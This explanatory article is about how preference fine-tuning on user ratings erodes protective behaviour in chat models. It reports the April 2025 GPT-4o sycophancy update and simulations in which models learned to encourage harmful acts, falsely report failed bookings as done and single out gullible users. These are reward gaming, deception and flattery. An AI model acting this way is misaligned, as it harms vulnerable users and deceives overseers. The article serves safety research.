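# Constrained fine-tuning methods that protect safety behaviours during preference updates

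## How a chat model is updated from user feedback

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Companies that run chat models fine-tune them repeatedly after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A preference update is a round of fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to give the responses that people or graders preferred.

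Preference updates generally make a model more pleasant and more useful. They can also weaken behaviours that nobody rewards, including some that protect people, such as pointing a suicidal person to help or declining to agree with a delusion. Constrained fine-tuning tries to prevent this by restricting what else may change while the model is trained toward what people like. How an update works determines where such a restriction could be applied.

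### The model as a distribution over responses

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning.

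Suppose a user mentions not wanting to wake up tomorrow. A model might have a 97% chance of offering crisis help in its response. An update changes that probability, but a drop to 90% would not be visible in any one conversation because each user sees only one sampled response.

The same few symbols serve for every method:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt: the conversation so far, including the user's latest message |
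| $y$ | a response |
| $\pi(y \mid x)$ | the policy: the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | the reference model: a frozen earlier model that serves as the baseline for drift |
| $r(x, y)$ | the reward: a score that rises with how much people prefer the response |
| $c(x, y)$ | the cost: a separate score for harmfulness, positive when the response is unsafe |
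| $\beta$ | the penalty strength: how heavily training charges for drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |

### The stages of post-training

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard post-training recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

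The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. Paid contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to imitate them.

Next comes a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

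$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ summed over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other.

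The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 1.3 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't show that a response is safe enough. This is one reason why methods that set a limit on harm use a separate cost function.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses and lowers that of the rest. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues included the drift term to curb over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts far enough will produce poor responses that still score well.

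Current practice follows this basic procedure but uses more rewards. In 2025, OpenAI said it combines rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that fit its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and that users like. The relative weights of the rewards shape the resulting model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of the few public accounts to give these weights, describes training a Llama model at Meta with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart.

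### Learning from preferences directly: DPO and KTO

Reinforcement learning is slow and often unstable, so many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises reward minus the drift charge has a known form, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Read backwards, any policy implies a reward, namely $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

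$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the implied chance of the right choice rises from 50% to 80% with $\beta = 1$, but only to 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, training therefore continues for longer and the policy moves further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

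DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), uses a single label per response, desirable or undesirable. It compares the response's log-ratio, $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model. The loss falls as the log-ratio rises above $z_0$ for a desirable response or drops below it for an undesirable one. Developers can correct for imbalance by weighting the two labels separately. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each thumbs-up ten to fifteen times as heavily as each thumbs-down. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples.

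All this suits user feedback, which arrives unpaired and lopsided. But the experiments mostly used academic preference datasets split into single labels, which differ from thumbs-up ratings in a live product. KTO also learns almost nothing from examples whose log-ratio lies very far from the reference point, which matters for rare cases. This helps when the label is a mistake, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also discard data that is hard to learn and necessary. Once an update has moved the policy far from a good crisis response, an occasional label favouring that response may do little to restore it.

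### Users and paid annotators

Annotators work under instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that covered how well they spotted potentially harmful output. They gave the contractors detailed guidelines and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues note that an annotator can misjudge what a user wanted.

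A user-feedback reward is a training signal built from users' reactions to a model's responses. These reactions are useful because users know what they wanted. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the reactions are also free to the company, allow continuous training without manual labelling, and fit its commercial interest in satisfied customers. OpenAI added such a reward, based on thumbs up and down, in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

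Users very rarely give explicit feedback. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers rated about 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant called Cider Chat. At Meta, about one message in a thousand received a heart. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.1% of ChatGPT conversations show signs of a serious mental health emergency, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). At that rate, a million conversations would include fewer than a thousand emergencies. If people in crisis pressed "dislike" as often as the users in Hong and colleagues' sample, those emergencies would yield one or two dislikes, among roughly 1,600 overall. The dislike rate for people in crisis is a guess and the figures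 come from different products, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

How a company labels responses that get no feedback matters as much. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on a million examples, labelling each response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Under this scheme, a good crisis response is labelled 0 if the user reads it, then closes the app and calls a friend without leaving a heart.

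Evidence is mixed on whether users penalise a model for refusing. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor marked down some valid refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. They relied on the safety reward to compensate, but it scored only responses to adversarial prompts, while the heart predictor scored responses to prompts from ordinary production traffic. A distressed user's message looks much more like production traffic than like an attack. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found users in logs of real conversations praising models that went along with inadequate requests. However, refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback. User feedback is therefore probably biased against unwelcome answers in some kinds of conversation, rather than uniformly biased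 against refusal.

Annotators have blind spots too, but a company can rewrite their guidelines when it discovers one.

### The protective behaviours at stake

A protective behaviour is a response pattern that guards the user's wellbeing. OpenAI has published the most explicit aims here, and its October 2025 work covered psychosis and mania, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The behaviours that an update puts at risk are these:

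- recognising signs of distress, calming the conversation down, and guiding the person toward professional care, all of which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) names as goals;
- pointing to crisis help when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm;
- not affirming delusional beliefs;
- not feeding an unhealthy emotional reliance on the model, and respecting the user's relationships with other people;
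- withholding agreement from a harmful plan or a shaky reading of events, however much the user wants it.

Safety behaviours are hardest to preserve in crisis conversations, where the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis or a similar emergency. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped his medication, that the presenters on the evening news have started speaking to him personally, and that his sister refuses to see it. He asks whether he should cut her off. The model could reply that he is noticing what others miss and that distance from doubters is healthy. Or it could reply that this sounds frightening, that it doesn't believe the presenters are addressing him, and that he should call his prescribing doctor today, perhaps with his sister beside him. If he rates the reply he gets, he will most likely give the agreeable one a thumbs-up or the protective one a thumbs-down.

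Suppose a reward model fitted to user ratings scores an agreeable reply at 2 and a protective one at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that users prefer the agreeable reply 88% of the time, and an update that follows this reward makes the chat model more likely to give it. An annotator with a good guideline would probably rank the protective reply higher.

Williams and colleagues built a test environment around this kind of conflict, in which simulated users say they strongly want to do something harmful and reward the chatbot for supporting it. They consider such feedback realistic only for certain minorities of users. The protective reply can still be warm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish empathic support from endorsement, and the second reply to the man offers support without endorsing what he believes.

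Four kinds of method try to preserve safety behaviours through a preference update. A KL penalty penalises any shift in the model's response probabilities away from those of the reference model, whether the shift is good or bad. In a second method, a separate model scores the harmfulness of responses, and training must keep that score under a limit while raising the reward. For principle-based preference data, people or models use written principles to select examples of the safety behaviours, which are mixed into the update as anchor data. Regression tests run the finished candidate through a set of conversations before deployment, and a release gate blocks it if the safety behaviours have weakened.

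## How optimising for user ratings weakens protective behaviour

The best-known case of a preference update going wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Any of these could do serious harm in a crisis conversation.

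### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in a single model. The April candidate combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen that memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

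The candidate then went through OpenAI's review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets for maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tests how its models answer questions about suicide and health, but its account gives no results for this candidate. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, based on their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

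OpenAI's deployment process had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of the review. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. A model that earns a thumbs-up through flattery will look like an improvement on such a test.

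OpenAI's metrics for the update were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and said a week later that this was the wrong call.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that A/B testers preferred responses from the candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but in both accounts the metrics outweighed the testers' judgement.

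The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI sought to soften the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

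The rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was itself too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was live for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases, and nobody has shown how many would have happened with a less agreeable model.

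Most of the changes OpenAI promised concern how it reviews models. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to trying models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. For training, it said it would refine its techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy and weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

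### How a modest weight changes which reply wins

OpenAI published no reward weights, but a small invented example shows how a new reward can dilute an old one. Take the man who believes that the news presenters are speaking to him. As before, user ratings score the agreeable reply at 2 and the protective reply at 0. Suppose the primary reward scores the protective reply at 1 and the agreeable one at 0.5, because the agreeable reply is at least warm and fluent. With a weight $w$ on user ratings, the combined reward is

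$$R = (1-w)\, r_{\text{primary}} + w\, r_{\text{user}}$$

The last column of the table applies the formula $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$ with $\beta = 0.1$. It assumes that these are the only two possible replies and that the reference model gives the agreeable one 3% of the time.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward of protective reply | Reward of agreeable reply | Chance of agreeable reply after training |
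|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 82% |

The replies score equally at a weight of 0.2. Below that weight, the trained model keeps the man safer than the reference model does, but above it he quickly becomes much less safe. The protective reply has the higher primary reward at every weight.

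Whether a weight is safe depends on how widely each reward's scores vary. If user ratings separated the two replies by 5 points instead of 2, a weight of 0.1 would be enough for the agreeable reply to score higher overall. The weights that Meta's researchers published for predicted hearts are therefore not enough to show how strongly the hearts influenced training.

On most prompts, the two rewards favour the same response. For example, someone who asks for working code will usually approve of code that works. The new reward can therefore improve the model in most conversations while reversing the result in the man's conversation.

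### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

People noticed HH's flattery because it was obvious. In 2024, Williams and colleagues found in simulations that training on user feedback can also produce harm that most users never encounter.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and KTO then updated it on those labels. The rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users' feedback in three of the four environments, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 128,000 opening situations.

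- In the therapy environment, users rewarded support for harmful wishes, such as using drugs or committing violence. The model learned to encourage them and even to offer advice on carrying them out.
- In the booking environment, the model's booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In the advice environment, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
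- In the politics environment, users revealed their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. This is surprising because iterated KTO finds better-rated behaviour only through random variation in the model's responses, and the starting model almost never behaved badly in most of the environments.

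At this stage every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic for therapy, so they created two groups of therapy users. Exploitable users, whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and gave sounder feedback. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the other 98% appropriately. It could give opposite advice to two prompts that differed only in the user's character traits.

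A model can treat users differently when the prompt contains a cue that distinguishes them. It earns the highest reward by encouraging only the 2% of users who reward encouragement, because encouraging the other 98% would lose their approval. The cue needn't be an explicit description, since the model still learned to target exploitable users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

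A company would find it hard to spot a model that harms only exploitable users. Even if the model harmed all of them, 98% of therapy conversations would look fine and the other 2% would get thumbs-up ratings. The models' scores on public sycophancy benchmarks often didn't change. The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much, because a trained model given a private scratchpad almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

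The experiment provides limited evidence about deployed products. The feedback came from language models, and Williams and colleagues call the advice environment unrealistic. Most results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, although Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training over longer ones was unstable. Real users also rate far fewer conversations, so an exploitable minority would provide much less feedback, though a service with hundreds of millions of users might still collect enough.

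Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Such a minority plausibly exists, but it is less certain that a production update would learn to single those users out.

### What real ratings show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published evidence from actual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality. In some, Claude had affirmed elaborate persecution stories with words such as "CONFIRMED", which is close to what the man with the news presenters wants to hear.

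Researchers classified more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than interactions overall. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas.

Users gave lower ratings when they could see the harm. When a conversation showed that someone had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. When it showed that a user had adopted a false belief, the share was above average, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. This fits Anderson and colleagues' argument that ratings reward what pleases users at the end of a turn, while regret or a damaged relationship may take weeks to appear. Training then optimises for the ratings because they are immediate and plentiful.

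These are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more protective reply. Sharma and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings, so they tested only one step of the process that Williams and colleagues simulated. They found that real users often reward this kind of behaviour.

A broader reward can remove much of this pressure towards distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out distorting replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of distorting ones, so the model didn't favour distortion strongly, as raw user ratings do, but it didn't select against it either. The prompts weren't typical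 of real use, and the grader was noisy.

User ratings still carry information worth keeping. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". In the Claude data, users also gave low ratings to advice they had come to regret. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it withdrew HH.

User ratings are unreliable when users can't see a fault in the response, as with the failed booking, or when the fault is what they asked for. In a crisis conversation, a user might give a thumbs-down because the reply was cold and formulaic, or because the model rightly refused to confirm a delusion. A reward based only on the rating penalises both replies equally.

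### From biased comparisons to a more agreeable model

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, that preference can become a strong one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

Their analysis begins with a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and with two groups of possible replies, those that agree and those that correct. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$ can shift the reward of one group relative to the other. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging the log-odds of their choices over such pairs:

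$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every pair, $B$ is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. But $B$ can be negative even when the agreeing reply wins most comparisons. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where it is very bad. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is slightly negative because the log-odds give the tenth pair so much weight.

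The reward model then learns the bias. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, agreeing replies receive an average reward exactly $B$ higher than correcting replies. If it describes them only roughly, agreeing replies still receive a higher average reward as long as $B$ is large enough compared with the error.

Training turns this reward gap into behaviour. Let $p$ be the chance that the model agrees with the false belief before the update. In the notation used so far, the chance afterwards is

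$$p' = p + \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over correcting replies. Agreement therefore rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the model agreed 10% of the time before the update, raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, and reward did not vary among agreeing responses or among disagreeing ones. The update would raise agreement to 20% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 87% with $\beta = 0.1$, which is well above the 60% rate at which raters chose it.

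The factor $p(1-p)$ partly protects behaviours that are already firm, since a model that never agrees with a false belief has no agreeing replies to reinforce. But rare failures can still become much more common. If the model agreed one time in a thousand, the same update with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that to about 5%. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can also make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$, even if correcting replies score better on average.

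Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per prompt, and scored the replies with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model generate several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others.

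Optimising the reward made the model more truthful on most of these prompts. But the prompts were mainly trivia-style questions, whose right answers are much easier to recognise than the right response to a frightened person. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so its exact percentages aren't reliable forecasts.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone who shares a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. In user feedback, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt. They haven't tested the conjecture, but the high ratings that Claude users gave after adopting false beliefs are consistent with it.

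They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the update from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. In the 60% example, this amount is 0.41, the same as the reward gap. They didn't train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only hint at what they believe.

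### Sources other than preference training

Preference training can't explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families, ranging from pre-training to release. They added claims such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only been pre-trained shifted toward the claimed answer, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

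The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin, appearing mostly after pre-training. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked whether it was sure. The pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. The released chat models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and some of those they had given with high confidence.

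Later training added this behaviour, but not always in the preference stage. In the Tülu 3 family it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of each training recipe caused the difference. Their tests scored single-letter answers, mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone in distress over several turns.

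Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, find that sycophancy emerges in the DPO stage of OLMo-3-7B. They retrained the model from its supervised checkpoint with six other methods that learn from positive and negative examples, including KTO, and each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing the most suspect training examples worked well against other unwanted behaviours, but removing up to 60,000 barely reduced sycophancy, so a company can't rely on finding and deleting flattering examples to prevent it.

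The model from before an update may therefore already be sycophantic. Keeping the new model close to it would then preserve that sycophancy along with the protective behaviours, much as OpenAI's rollback from HH left users with GG.

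## What it means to preserve a behaviour

A company updates a model to change some of its responses, so it can't require all of them to stay the same. It has to decide which responses count as protective, how often the new model must give them, and whether a gain elsewhere can make up for a failure. The four kinds of method differ on these points, so the same model can meet the standard of one and fail another's.

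### A hundred crises in a hundred thousand conversations

Suppose a chat model has 100,000 conversations, 100 of them with users in crisis. The reference model responds protectively in 99% of the crisis conversations, so it fails in about one. If an update lowers that rate to 89%, the new model fails in about eleven. As a share of all conversations, these failures rise from 0.001% to 0.011%.

OpenAI's figures suggest that crises are about this rare. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The post gave no share of conversations, so it doesn't confirm The Star's figure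 of under 0.1%.

For suicide, the share of conversations probably lies between the share of users and the share of messages. Someone who talks about suicide in one conversation may have a dozen others that week, so crises should make up a smaller share of conversations than of users. But a crisis conversation also contains many messages with no sign of suicidal thinking, so crises should make up a larger share of conversations than of messages, unless crisis conversations run much longer than others. The 0.1% in the example falls within that range. The Decoder reports that Sharma and colleagues found a similar rate for a related harm in their study of Claude, where about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

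OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the 0.15% rate to 900 million weekly users, which gives more than 1.35 million people a week. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because a detector sensitive enough to find most crises also flags many harmless conversations. The medical information service epocrates describes a classifier of mental health content that caught 87% of the relevant conversations and ignored 95% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations that included 100 crises, a crisis detector with the same accuracy would find 87 of the crises and wrongly flag about 5,000 ordinary conversations. A company would therefore struggle to check a 99% success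 rate by counting failures in live traffic.

Whether 99% is realistic depends on the test. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its latest models responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of single messages showing clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In multi-turn conversations, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has since claimed about 99% for newer models in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Results from real chats are much worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 69 messages in which people expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after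 9.9%.

### Behaviour and wording

Many different replies can protect the same person. Let $S(x)$ be the set of protective responses to a prompt $x$. The chance that the model behaves protectively is then

$$P_{\text{prot}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S(x)} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Preserving the behaviour means keeping this sum high. Keeping every term in it the same would preserve the wording too, but that is a much stricter requirement and often the wrong one.

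A penalty on drift from the reference model can be larger for an update that improves a safety behaviour than for one that damages it. Suppose a woman writes that she has been thinking about ending her life. The reference model has a 90% chance of replying curtly that it can't help and that she should contact a crisis line. It has a 9% chance of giving a warmer reply that includes the crisis line but also asks whether she is in danger now and who could come and sit with her. The remaining 1% is an unprotective reply. If an update swaps the chances of the curt and warm replies, it moves 81 percentage points of probability, but the protective total stays at 99% and most people would call the result an improvement. A different update could lower the curt reply to 80% and the warm one to 8%, leaving the unprotective reply at 12%. That update moves only 11 points, but the model now fails twelve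 times as often.

The same words can also stop protecting the user as a conversation develops. If the woman answers that she rang the crisis line and nobody picked up, repeating the curt reply gives her no further help. Or she might ask about the safe dose of a sleeping pill, which is routine in most conversations but alarming in hers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training a model to use earlier signs of distress when it interprets a later request. The model is meant to refuse the unsafe parts, calm the situation and guide the user toward support, without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

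A model also needs to do more than respond warmly. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, tested 25 models on 718 dialogues written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognised the distress but offered no useful resources, such as a hotline, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which summarises a TIME report. A test that looked only for sympathetic language would have passed many of those replies.

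The behaviour of an over-cautious reference model isn't worth preserving. A model might respond protectively in 99 of 100 crises but also recite a crisis script in 5% of ordinary conversations, including to novelists and to people grieving for a relative. If there are about 100,000 ordinary conversations for every 100 crises, that model would recite about 5,000 unwanted scripts, which the 99% figure doesn't measure. Anthropic counts over-refusal as a fault and tests for it with harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention.

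Reducing excess caution can weaken some protection. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back on users, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. It then had both models continue older conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%, a gap that Anthropic attributes largely to this choice. Opus 4.5 still did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy tests, so the company may well have made the right trade-off. A rule that kept the earlier wording would have ruled out that trade-off.

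### Penalties and constraints

OpenAI treated bad behaviour as a penalty when it let good metrics outweigh its testers' unease about the HH model update. It later promised to block launches over behavioural problems, which would turn the penalty into a constraint that good metrics could not outweigh.

A penalty subtracts from a model's reward for each failure, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A constraint instead rules out every model whose harm exceeds a set limit, however high its reward. Suppose an update adds 0.01 to the reward in each of the 99,900 ordinary conversations, 999 in total, but causes ten more failures in crises. With a penalty of 50 per failure, the update loses 500 and still looks worthwhile. A penalty of 100 would be just enough to reject it, but would still allow an update that caused the same failures and added 0.02 per conversation. A constraint of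 at most one failure per hundred crises would reject both updates.

With the right price, however, a penalty produces exactly the same model as a constraint. Let $G(\pi)$ be the average reward minus the charge for drift, let $h(\pi)$ be the expected share of crisis responses that aren't protective, and let $d$ be the limit on that share. Maximising $G$ subject to $h \le d$ is equivalent to solving

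$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\,G(\pi) - \lambda\,(h(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

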